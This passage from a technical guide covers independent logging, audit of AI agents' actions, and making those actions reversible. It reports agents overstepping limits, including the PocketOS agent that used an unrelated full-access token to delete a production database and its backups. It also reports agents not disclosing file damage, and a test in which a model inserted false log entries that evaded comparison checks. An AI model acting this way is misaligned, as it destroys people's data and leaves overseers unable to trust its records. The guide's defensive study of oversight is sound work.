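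To test this, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or added something in one place in each copy. They kept only alterations that a strong model couldn't reliably spot when given the original for comparison. Three AI models and a panel of people then judged single records.

| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Clean records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
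| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% overstates how well it did, because it also flagged two in five of the clean records. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged the faithful records more often. Newer models may do better, but no reader can check a record against a reply that wasn't saved.

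Using the records, the models still correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An organisation can reasonably use a harness's log to find out why a report went wrong, but the log is weak evidence in a dispute about what the harness did.

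### Adding a second writer

A second writer is a system outside the harness that keeps its own record of what the agent did. Whatever else a harness does, it has to call the model and it has to act on files, databases or other services, so those are the two places to watch. The procedure is as follows:

1. At the model connection, every request and reply passes through a proxy, a small program that forwards the traffic and keeps a copy.
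2. At the point of effect, another program records what the agent's actions did. Dai and colleagues logged every process that started and every file that changed. An organisation would use the logs of its database, mail gateway and dashboard.
3. The harness gets no permission to write to this outside ledger and no network route except through the proxy. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest hash.
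4. After the run, software splits the ledger and the harness's record into small units, such as one piece of text or one tool result, and compares them in both directions.

Comparing the ledger with the record reveals omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and invented or changed entries, which appear only in the record. Company auditors make a similar comparison when they trace confirmations from third parties into a firm's books.

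In the late-payments example where the harness failed to log a misspelt query, the proxy would have a copy because the query was in one of the model's replies. The first comparison would report the query as missing from the record. If the harness had instead logged a check of the monthly counts that never took place, the second comparison would find no such check in the ledger. Neither comparison would reveal the missing month, because both accounts would show that the query returned 11,550.

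The main test used 84 runs on three harnesses, with a model the researchers hadn't used before. They fixed all the comparison rules before the first run. The checks detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those records, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from them.

Each record format needed a rule of 15 to 26 lines, and three of the five formats also needed exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes. In an earlier test, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations, but they also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records when they had only the exemptions planned beforehand. After the researchers added exemptions for the causes they found, the checks flagged only one clean record. An organisation is likely to see similar false alarms at first with each new harness.

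The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that the rules would miss. It succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts, all through the same gap in the rules. A one-line fix made after the first 50 attempts caught all of the second 50, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

Monitoring only the model connection would not be enough. In another test, the researchers made a harness report failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in the record, and the proxy copied the false reports. The operating system's record of how each test process ended exposed all 11 cases, with no false alarms on 14 normal runs. A proxy would also miss the corrupted tool results in Tao and Yin's experiment. To catch them, an organisation would need the database's own copy of the result, or a hash of it.

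These runs were all programming tasks that took at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to a week of analysis across several databases. The method should transfer more easily, because a database query is as simple to log from outside as a file change.

### One claim about March's emails

Comparing two accounts is most useful when someone has made a definite claim about an agent. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm's agent may email attachments to outsiders only under a pre-approved permission, and the firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as it stands, because the firm doesn't specify a period, policy or records.

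Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, each of which needs a permission for that recipient and attachment. Three systems keep the relevant records: the agent logs its actions, an authorisation server logs permissions, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. Before anyone opens those records, the auditor fixes the rule for reaching one of three verdicts:

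- The claim is **supported** if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant email and that each one met the policy.
- It is **contradicted** if the records establish that even one email broke the policy.
- It is **undecidable** in every other case, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

The case then moves through five states of the evidence.

| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
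|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable | Settings don't show which emails went out |
| First email: all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the approval came four seconds before delivery | This email met the policy | Three separate writers confirm it |
| Second email: someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the complete permission log has no match | Claim contradicted | The email went out without the required permission |
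| Third email: the agent's entry names no permission, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable | A permission may have existed |
| The agent's signed log verifies and has three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Fourth email undecidable | People share the account, so someone else may have sent it |

The second email depends on the difference between a click and a permission. The click happened in the agent's own interface, and only the agent's side recorded it. It shows that someone using a certain account pressed a button. The permission comes from a server that the agent's team doesn't control. A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) likewise states that confirmations like this click "do not by themselves constitute authorization". An approval for a board report needs the same separation, so the gate, not the harness, should record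 what the reviewer approved.

The auditor should report the lost log as a separate finding, but can't treat it as proof that the third email broke the policy. The fourth email shows that a verified signature isn't enough, because every entry in the agent's log may be genuine while one delivery has no entry.

### Why an agent's own log can't settle the claim

Zhao proves this limit with two hypothetical histories that leave identical records. In one, the agent sends two emails in March, both with permission, and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and doesn't log it. The claim holds only in the first history.

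An auditor who reads only that log has to reach the same verdict in both histories. That verdict must be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the log don't help, because they protect the same two entries in both histories. A mail gateway that every email must pass through does help, because its log has a third delivery in only one history.

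One proven exception, such as the second email, is enough to refute the claim. The proof assumes that the independent writers are accurate and that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. It establishes the minimum an auditor needs, but not that any particular set of records is enough. Zhao hasn't tried the method on a working system.

Draft standards don't remove the limit. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for agents with a SHA-256 chain and optional signatures. According to Shaw, a later revision adds signed statements that the log is complete. If the agent or its operator signs these statements, they are not independent evidence. Another draft, on the IETF's site, proposes an audit architecture in which different parts of a system generate records. This would give an auditor more to compare if different teams controlled those parts.

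The same reasoning applies to a claim that a named reviewer approved every agent-produced figure in this year's board papers. The gate's log can't prove this, because it has no entry for a figure that bypassed the gate. It's better to start with the published papers in the board secretary's archive, list their figures, trace each to its source, and look for an approval of every one that an agent produced. When a vendor offers "tamper-proof logs", a company buying an agent can simply ask which record the agent doesn't write.

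### Costs, privacy and routes around the log

The computing overhead is small. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event with every protection, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Dai and colleagues' proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. Their ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the harnesses' own records, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. Storing only what the comparison needs would reduce this to 1.08 times.

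An organisation that can't change its harness can monitor the agent from the operating system instead. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature, to observe both the model traffic and what the agent's programs do. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentLoupe* that such tools lose track of actions that happen later or in an unrelated program. Their tool labels each exchange with the model and carries the label to the resulting files and connections, which slowed the system by less than 8% on average. Whoever administers the machine can presumably turn such a tool off, so its log should go directly to another team.

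Privacy is a more serious problem, because a full copy of the model traffic duplicates every customer name the agent read. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule requires. For the email claim, it would be enough to keep the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the sending program, without the text of any email. Dai and colleagues' comparison needs more than these fields, because it matches the wording itself.

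Where the content has to stay, encryption can limit who reads it. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. However, the keys all derive from a batch key, so anyone who obtained that key through a court order could read every event in the batch. Deleting one event's key also doesn't erase the event while the batch key exists, because the deleted key can be derived again.

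Brömme suggests creating an outside checkpoint immediately for each high-risk event, such as an approval or data transfer, and grouping routine events into periodic batches. Batching saves money without losing anything if the routine events still go into the log. If the organisation doesn't log them, it can no longer support a claim about "every" action.

The hardest gap to close is an action that bypasses both components that write the record. Kodathala tested an authorisation gateway with two agent runtimes whose built-in file and web tools were still enabled. The model used those tools without ever calling the gateway, so the gateway had nothing to log. Dai and colleagues avoided this by confining each run so that it could connect only through the proxy. No other connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs, and the confinement didn't stop any model calls from completing.

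Confining the late-payments agent would mean that the database accepts the agent's queries only through the logged route and that the agent has no other password for the payments tables. The team can then test for leaks by looking in the ledger for each of last month's changes to the dashboard's table. If a change has no entry, that points to a route nobody had closed. This test still wouldn't catch a manager who reads a figure on the screen and types it into a briefing, because neither log would record that.

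The team that runs the agent should not also control the ledger, because it could then alter the agent's records and the ledger to match. In a small company, one team may have to do both, and the model provider's copy of the calls is then useful as a third record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in their main test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned only about three-quarters of the calls. An organisation that plans to rely on these copies should therefore check, before a dispute arises, that it can retrieve them.

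## Making agent actions reversible

An outside ledger can show that the agent saved 11,550 to the dashboard's table on Monday morning, but nobody can restore the earlier total without a copy of it. An organisation therefore has to prepare for rollback before the agent acts, because it can't count on someone stopping the agent partway through. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

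### An order of preference

The safest arrangement keeps a wrong change away from anything other people use. For the dashboard, the options run from best to worst as follows:

1. Work on a copy. The agent edits its own copy of the dashboard's table, and the team deletes the copy if the work goes wrong.
2. Stage the change and show the difference. The new total waits in a holding area, and a reviewer sees the old and new values side by side.
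3. Commit after approval. Software outside the agent applies exactly the change that the reviewer approved.
4. Keep a snapshot, a saved copy of the table from just before the commit, because reviewers sometimes approve wrong figures.
5. Compensate, which means taking a later action that offsets the effect, such as a refund or a correction. This is for cases where exact restoration is impossible.

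An organisation can combine all five. The first three can stop a wrong total before anyone relies on it, while the last two only help afterwards. Much analytic work needs only the first, since an agent can answer the late-payments question with read access and a scratch table. But the live table may change while the agent works on its copy, so the software has to compare the two before it commits anything.

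### Transactions, branches and sagas

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. To replace the dashboard's total, the agent might delete the old row and then insert a new one. Without a transaction, if the connection failed between the two steps, the dashboard would have no total. Inside a transaction, both changes are provisional until the database receives a COMMIT command. A crash or a ROLLBACK before then discards both.

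Database designers summarise a transaction's guarantees as ACID. Atomicity means that either all of its changes take effect or none do, consistency means that the result obeys the database's rules, isolation means that simultaneous transactions don't interfere, and durability means that committed changes survive a crash. The wrong total of 11,550 would satisfy all four, because it is a valid number.

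ROLLBACK also can't undo a transaction that has already committed. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool for the database SQLite that commits each update before it returns a result. A later ROLLBACK had no open transaction to undo, so an agent told to "roll back if the total looks wrong" would fail with this tool. Holding the transaction open until Ruth Calder has reviewed the report isn't practical either, because long transactions can slow or block other people's work.

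A branch, which is a separate line of versions of a table, suits longer reviews because the agent can write to it while everyone else reads the main line. Some table formats, such as Apache Iceberg, store each version of a table as a list of data files. A new version shares the unchanged files with the old one, so keeping both readable takes little extra storage.

Suppose an agent repairs the month table in a branch by adding the missing month. It reruns the query there and gets 12,600. Calder compares the branch with the main version, sees one new row and approves the change, and the software makes the branch the main version. If the repair later proves wrong, the team can return to the previous version. An analyst can also query the version of 12 January until a clean-up job deletes the old files, so the team has to set the retention period deliberately.

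Neither method covers work that spans several systems with no shared transaction. For that, database researchers proposed sagas in 1987. As Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe the idea, a saga breaks a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating step. An agent that updates a forecast with bought-in data might have this saga:

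| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| Order credit data from a supplier | Cancel the order, for a £50 fee |
| Load the data into a new table | Delete the table |
| Publish the revised forecast | Republish the previous forecast |
| Email the planner | Send a correction |

If publishing fails, the software deletes the table and then cancels the order. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later ones may depend on earlier ones. The organisation has still lost £50. Since each step commits on its own, someone may also have used the new table before it was deleted.

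### Five classes of reversibility

An organisation has to know whether it can undo an action before it can decide how much protection the action needs. Waghmare and Sufi sort the actions of agents' tools into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Analytic example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the payments table | Act alone |
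| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Editing a private draft with a saved copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost | Ordering data with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who can open the payments tables | Ask each time |
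| R4, irreversible | No step is enough | Emailing customer data to an outsider | Never without explicit authorisation |

The class doesn't reflect how much harm the action could do in the meantime, so it supplements the review tiers rather than replacing them.

Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The account taking the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of the old values can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. By April, the dashboard's total fails the third condition because people beyond the agent's control have been reading it for three months.

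Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By this classification, more than half of the 203 tools that change something have irreversible effects. These are draft judgements about what the tools can do, and they don't measure how often agents do it.

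Many MCP tools come with labels from their makers that indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes and found that the results differed from their own classification for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The labels were stricter for 85 tools and laxer for 33. They can't express compensation, so no tool could be classed as R2 from its labels. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the labels could have acted without the approval that the researchers' classes require.

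The researchers' own classes are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools with help from an AI system and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Of the 31 tools that the draft placed in R1, Sufi kept only one there. Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches, so the match rate doesn't measure accuracy. The review does suggest that people too readily claim that an action can be reversed exactly. An organisation should test the tools it uses before relying on anyone's label.

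A tool's class can also depend on how the agent uses it. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore lower a tool's class only when its arguments match a specific safe form, and treat any tool they don't recognise as R4.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four similar classes to decide how far back an agent should go when a user changes a request halfway through. Its rule finds the earliest lasting action that conflicts with the new request and redoes the work from there. If a finance manager decided to leave out disputed invoices after the agent had already emailed a total, the agent could keep its exploration of the tables, send a correction and recalculate. In tests with simulated tools, the rule matched the quality of a full restart, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

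Blocking every action that lacks an undo path can make an agent worse at its tasks. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse an action, scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is too low. They tested it with six models in three customer-service settings, and average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. Weaker models on airline bookings gained the most, but the two strongest models scored lower on those bookings with the gate than without it. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

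### Restoring without erasing later work

Restoring a table from a snapshot can bring back the right value but erase changes people have made since. For example, if the dashboard's table also has a count of open disputes, and a colleague updates it on Tuesday, restoring an earlier snapshot would undo that update.

| | Late payments | Open disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot before the agent's change | 12,000 | 40 |
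| After the agent's change on Monday | 11,550 | 40 |
| After the colleague's change on Tuesday | 11,550 | 43 |
| Result of restoring the snapshot | 12,000 | 40 |
| Result of a conditional restore | 11,550 | 43 |
| Result of a three-way merge | 12,000 | 43 |

Restoring the snapshot removes the agent's total but also resets the disputes to 40, without warning the colleague. A conditional restore first checks whether the table is still as the agent left it. Here the table has changed, so the software does not alter it and leaves the decision to a person.

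A three-way merge compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version. It restores the 12,000 because only the agent changed the late payments, and it keeps the 43 because only the colleague changed the disputes. If the colleague had instead corrected the late payments to 12,600, both would have changed the same value, and the merge should leave that value for a person to settle.

Waghmare and Sufi tested these three methods on four variants of a text file. All three undid the agent's edit when nobody had changed the file afterward. When a later edit was in a separate paragraph, the snapshot erased it every time, the conditional restore left the file unchanged every time, and the merge removed only the agent's edit. When the later edit was on the same line as the agent's, the snapshot erased it and the other two methods left the file unchanged. If the software couldn't save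 the earlier state, it did not apply the agent's edit.

Databases behaved similarly. In one test, an agent's tool created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo step deleted the table along with the row. Because the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, a check that compares only the start and the end would count this as a perfect recovery. In Git, a system that stores versions of files, a colleague made a commit after the agent's. Undoing "the last commit" then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

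In a database, a conditional update can undo a change without overwriting a later correction. For the dashboard, the command would be `UPDATE dashboard SET value = 12000 WHERE name = 'late payments' AND value = 11550`. The final condition makes the command do nothing if someone has already corrected the total. In the SQLite tests, this kind of update restored the right row, left later edits to other rows alone and never overwrote a newer value.

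Waghmare and Sufi tested small constructed files and tables, with edits always made one after another. The tests didn't cover two people saving at the same moment, which could still cause a conflict.

### Who writes the undo step

Several research systems try to automate recovery for agents. They differ mostly in where the undo steps come from.

SagaLLM applies sagas to agents. According to Perera and colleagues, a language model plans the work, finds a compensating step to undo each action and writes the code, and a person validates the plan. After a failure, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. The weakness is that undoing the work depends on the same kind of model that can make mistakes in the task itself.

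STRATUS, as Kang and colleagues describe it, divides its work into limited transactions and saves the state before each one. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the system's actions. The system commits or reverts each transaction based on a score of how severe the situation has become.

Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, logs every tool call outside the model. When a call fails, RAC retries it, looks for an alternative tool and, if neither works, reverses everything in the log. It uses undo steps specified by the agent's developer or, failing that, by the tool's maker, and asks a model only if it finds neither.

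*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes ACID-Agent, a data analysis system that treats each round of exploring, running code and checking as one transaction. If the check fails, the system discards the round and tries again, so the failed work never enters the agent's memory or its saved files.

| System | Who writes the undo step | What the design promises | What researchers measured |
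|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model | Undo steps run in reverse after a failure | 1 of 3 group-booking runs succeeded, in Perera and colleagues' modified version |
| STRATUS | An undo agent, from the stack of actions | A transaction that makes things worse gets reverted | Kang and colleagues describe it but didn't test it |
| RAC | The developer or toolmaker, otherwise a model | Every logged action with a known undo step gets reversed | 2 of 3 group-booking runs succeeded |
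| ACID-Agent | Nobody, for files in its own workspace | Only checked work enters the workspace | Scores on data-analysis tasks |

In the group-booking test, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the system then had to cancel the first two. Two versions of an ordinary agent failed all three runs, although one had instructions on how to recover. The results in the table used Gemini 2.5 Flash. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs, including RAC. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that a recovery layer doesn't guarantee recovery.

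The comparison with SagaLLM may also depend on the repairs that Perera and colleagues made to its published code, which didn't work. On complex problems, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times as efficient as SagaLLM in both time and tokens (the units of text that models process), but it used about twice as many tokens on the group booking. In one test with no budget limit, SagaLLM got stuck replanning and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations (actions that undo earlier ones).

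A more worrying gap in RAC is that it treats any tool without a known undo step as having no effects. Perera and colleagues defend this by noting that harmless tools, such as one that prints text, have no undo step either. But an email tool may also lack one, and RAC would then report a rollback even though a customer had already received the email. An organisation should assume that any unclassified tool has effects, as Waghmare and Sufi do.

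The evidence for ACID-Agent concerns the quality of its analysis. On the benchmark KramaBench, it scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same underlying model. In one part of the benchmark, leaving failed attempts in the workspace lowered its score from 90.0% to 78.3%, which is a good reason to discard failed work promptly. But the system can discard only what its checks catch, and a query that returns clean data for only eleven months of a year might well pass them.

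### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Aquino (2026) interviewed the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, for the fullest account, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in staging, a test environment separate from the live service.

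The agent found that a credential didn't match and chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file that gave full access to Railway's API. The volume had the same name in staging and production, and the API didn't require confirmation. The agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, and customers lost their reservation records.

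TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were lost too because they were on the same volume as the live data. PocketOS had to start rebuilding its records by hand. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reported after Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have made this much easier. Anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, says the agent bypassed the company's protections by using an old route meant for scripts. The risk had come up before in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum in which a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April and an employee explains that such deletions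 are permanent. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the loss, because the agent could not have reached production. The 48-hour delay or a backup under a separate account would have reduced the loss to an interruption. PocketOS did have written safety rules for the agent, but they failed. A confirmation step would have helped only if a person had to complete it, since an agent that can send a delete command can usually also send "yes".

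### File damage by agents

PocketOS is one case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses, mostly for programming. Of the 290, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness.

Where the reports indicate whether the user could recover, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, 31% were easy to repair and 29% took considerable effort. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so an organisation can't rely on the agent to report the damage. However, people are more likely to report dramatic losses than small ones, and the percentages don't show how often agents damage files.

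Zhong and colleagues argue that the usual tools for undoing changes don't work well for agents. Git misses files outside its folder and files the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete Git's history. File systems that restore a whole earlier state may discard the user's own changes along with the agent's. The researchers therefore built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files.

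YoloFS holds all the agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them, and the agent can't commit them itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if the result looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be reversed, so YoloFS asks the user before giving the agent access to sensitive files.

In one test, Claude Code ran 11 ordinary-looking commands that did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deletes documents. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, it succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% against 98%) and interrupted the user less than half as often. The projects in the damage test had at most 41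 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot.

The three cases that Claude Code accepted are the most relevant to analysis. In one, a setup script replaced the project's settings with standard ones, and the model treated the change as expected. A new total on the dashboard would look just as normal. Staging would keep the 11,550 figure reversible, but someone would still have to count the months. YoloFS also covers only files, so it could not have stopped the PocketOS agent from sending a delete command to Railway.

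### Where recovery breaks down

Shared credentials weaken several controls at once. If the agent and the backup software use the same account, the agent can delete both the data and its backup, as at PocketOS. The late-payments agent needs its own account, with read access to the payments tables and write access only to its staging area. A different account should own the snapshots, and the agent's account should not be able to delete them or shorten their retention period.

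Restoring the agent can repeat an outside effect, just as a careless replay can. If the agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before it emailed the planner, it will probably send the email again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects to limit such retries. A common safeguard is to attach a unique identifier to each request so that the receiving service can recognise and ignore repeats. The service has to support this, and the identifier has to be in a log that the restore doesn't roll back.

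Undo steps can fail. The supplier may refuse a late cancellation, or the account may have lost its permissions. In RAC's published procedure, the first compensation that fails ends the rollback and sends the user an error, which leaves the earlier actions in place. It's safer to record the failure, continue with any undo steps that don't depend on the failed one, and give a named person a list of what still needs undoing.

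Disclosure can't be reversed. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that once the wrong recipient has read an email, nobody can make it unread. The organisation can change a leaked password or ask the recipient to delete a customer list, but it can't make the information secret again. In Zhong and colleagues' study, leaked secrets made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks.

Prevention must account for what the agent has already read. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any call able to send data out as R4 once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they could identify the action that carried out an attack. The rule would have paused all 29 of these actions, while a rule requiring approval before every change would have paused 18.

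It added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 in 1,209 harmless runs. But all 11 extra catches depend on counting a web request as a possible leak, which is reasonable because the requested address can contain data. Nobody answered the approval requests, so the test doesn't show how many attacks a person would have refused.

### Running a restore drill

A backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work, or may not work as people expect, and it's much better to discover this in a drill. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, another thread on Railway's forum, a user tried to retrieve data from a deleted volume within the 48 hours. Railway had kept the data but frozen the volume, so none of the usual commands worked. The user needed a link that Railway had emailed to the workspace's administrators.

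A drill for the dashboard could run as follows:

1. Make a separate copy of the dashboard's table and of the systems that feed it, with outgoing email redirected to a test inbox.
2. Let an agent make 20 known wrong changes, including one that triggers an email.
3. Have colleagues make 40 legitimate edits afterwards, some of them to the same rows.
4. Using the agent's account, try to delete the snapshots. The attempt should fail.
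5. Ask someone who didn't set up the drill to undo the agent's changes, using only the written instructions and their normal access.

Suppose the results are these:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time from the alarm to a usable dashboard | 50 minutes |
| Age of the newest usable snapshot | 6 hours |
| Agent's changes removed | 20 of 20 |
| Colleagues' later edits preserved | 37 of 40 |
| Outside effects repeated | 1 duplicate email |
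| Undo steps that failed | 1 of 12 |
| Extra people needed | 1 administrator |

A team that measured only the first three would call this a success and miss that the restore destroyed three colleagues' edits, emailed the planner twice and depended on an administrator who might have been on holiday. Each of these faults needs a repair and another drill. Even ten consecutive drills without a fault would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the same formula used for clean audits.

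The drill should also test how far back the team can go. Crane knew within moments that something was wrong, so a 48-hour window would have been enough. The dashboard error went unnoticed from January to April, which is longer than that window or even a month of snapshots would have covered. The organisation should keep snapshots for longer than its errors usually stay hidden, and it can use the daily copies behind the provenance record for this.

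After three months, the team can use the old copy to work out the correct total and then replace only the 11,550, if it's still there. They should not restore the whole table, because that would erase everything colleagues have entered since the copy was made. Anything people have done with the wrong total in the meantime has to be corrected separately.

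## Withdrawing an output that others have already used

In April the team replaces the 11,550 on the dashboard with 12,600. That corrects the dashboard, but not the work people have based on the wrong total since January. Suppose the sales director copied it into a February briefing for regional managers, and the planner built next year's forecast on it. Ruth Calder had approved her report on condition that nobody used it in the forecast yet, but the planner took the total from the dashboard, which didn't show that condition. The finance department then used the forecast in a budget request for collections staff.

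The organisation has to withdraw the figure, which means marking it as no longer valid and correcting everything that relied on it:

1. Freeze further reuse while someone checks whether the figure is wrong.
2. Mark it withdrawn once they have confirmed the error.
3. Follow the recorded links to everything derived from it.
4. Sort those items by how much harm the error could do.
5. Rerun or correct each one.
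6. Notify the people who relied on them.
7. Record what happened to each item and close the case.

### Freezing and marking the figure

The freeze comes first because confirming an error can take days. The dashboard shows "under review" instead of the total, agents can't retrieve it, and any scheduled job that reads it stops. If the alarm was false, someone lifts the freeze and the organisation has lost only some time.

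*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests a repair method for agents' memory, where summaries, cached results and saved procedures may all derive from a fact that later changes. The method withdraws every affected item before repairing any of them. Repairs took about half as long without the withdrawal step, but all the outdated items stayed in use in the meantime.

Every released output needs a status that can change after approval, such as current, under review, withdrawn or replaced. The status should come with its date, the reason for it, the name of the person who decided and a link to any replacement. This information has to appear beside the output, because few people will check a separate register before they copy a number. The withdrawn version stays in the provenance record for auditors, but ordinary searches should no longer return it.

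### Finding everything that depends on it

The provenance record links each result to its sources, and a withdrawal follows those links in the other direction. The search is short enough to state in full:

1. Mark the earliest wrong item as affected and put it on a list.
2. Take an item off the list and look up everything that derives from it.
3. Mark each of those items that isn't already marked, and add it to the list.
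4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.
5. Work through the marked items so that each comes after everything it derives from, and repair, replace or withdraw it.
6. Release a repaired item only when it has passed its checks and everything it depends on is back in service.

Step 3 skips items that are already marked, so the search ends even if two items depend on each other. A person has to decide where to start repairing such a loop.

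The 11,550 is wrong because the month table lacked a row, so the search should start from that table as it stood on 12 January. Starting from the dashboard would miss any other result that used the same table. The first pass finds the query's total, and the second finds the dashboard value and the report that Calder rejected. The third finds the briefing and the forecast, and the fourth finds the budget request. The board's report isn't on the list because the version Calder approved counted payments by their own dates. In January the team looked only for other reports that used the month table, so it missed the dashboard's saved value, which this search would have found.

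The search depends heavily on complete links, because a missing link can hide everything beyond it. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. These results are roughly what we would expect if a typical item were 19 links from the source, since 0.99¹⁹ is about 0.83. The budget request is only four links from the month table, so losing 1% of links at random would give about a 4% chance of missing it.

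Some of the items the search finds will still be right. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 24 facts, six of them wrong, and had the agents store yes-or-no conclusions. When the researchers corrected a fact, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on it were wrong, because the rest had enough support from other facts. Similarly, a mention of "more than 10,000 late payments" in the briefing would be true with either total.

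Calculated figures rarely survive in this way. In a second test, where each answer was needed to look up the next, 94% to 100% of the affected intermediate answers changed. The forecast is more like these chains of lookups, so the planner should expect it to be wrong.

Chae and colleagues also had language models record only the links they selected as important. In the longest chains, following these links reached only about half of the dependent conclusions, but nearly all of the wrong ones. However, one model used about 40 times as many tokens to choose the links as the shorter repair list saved. Most organisations will find it simpler to record every link and recheck everything the search finds.

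### Correcting the dependents

Repairs have to start at the source, because nobody can recalculate the budget request until the forecast is right. Warnings should go out in order of possible harm, greatest first. The search finds the budget request last, but its owner should be warned first because someone may act on the request any day.

Suppose one clerk can handle 1,900 late payments a year, and the department had seven clerks when it made the request.

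| Item | With the wrong total | With the right total | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 11,550 | 12,600 | Software replaces the value and adds a note |
| February briefing | Fall of 3.75% | Rise of 5% | The sales director sends a correction to every recipient |
| Forecast | 11,117 | 13,230 | The planner reruns and checks it |
| Budget request | Six clerks | Seven clerks | Finance recalculates it, and the budget committee reconsiders its decision |

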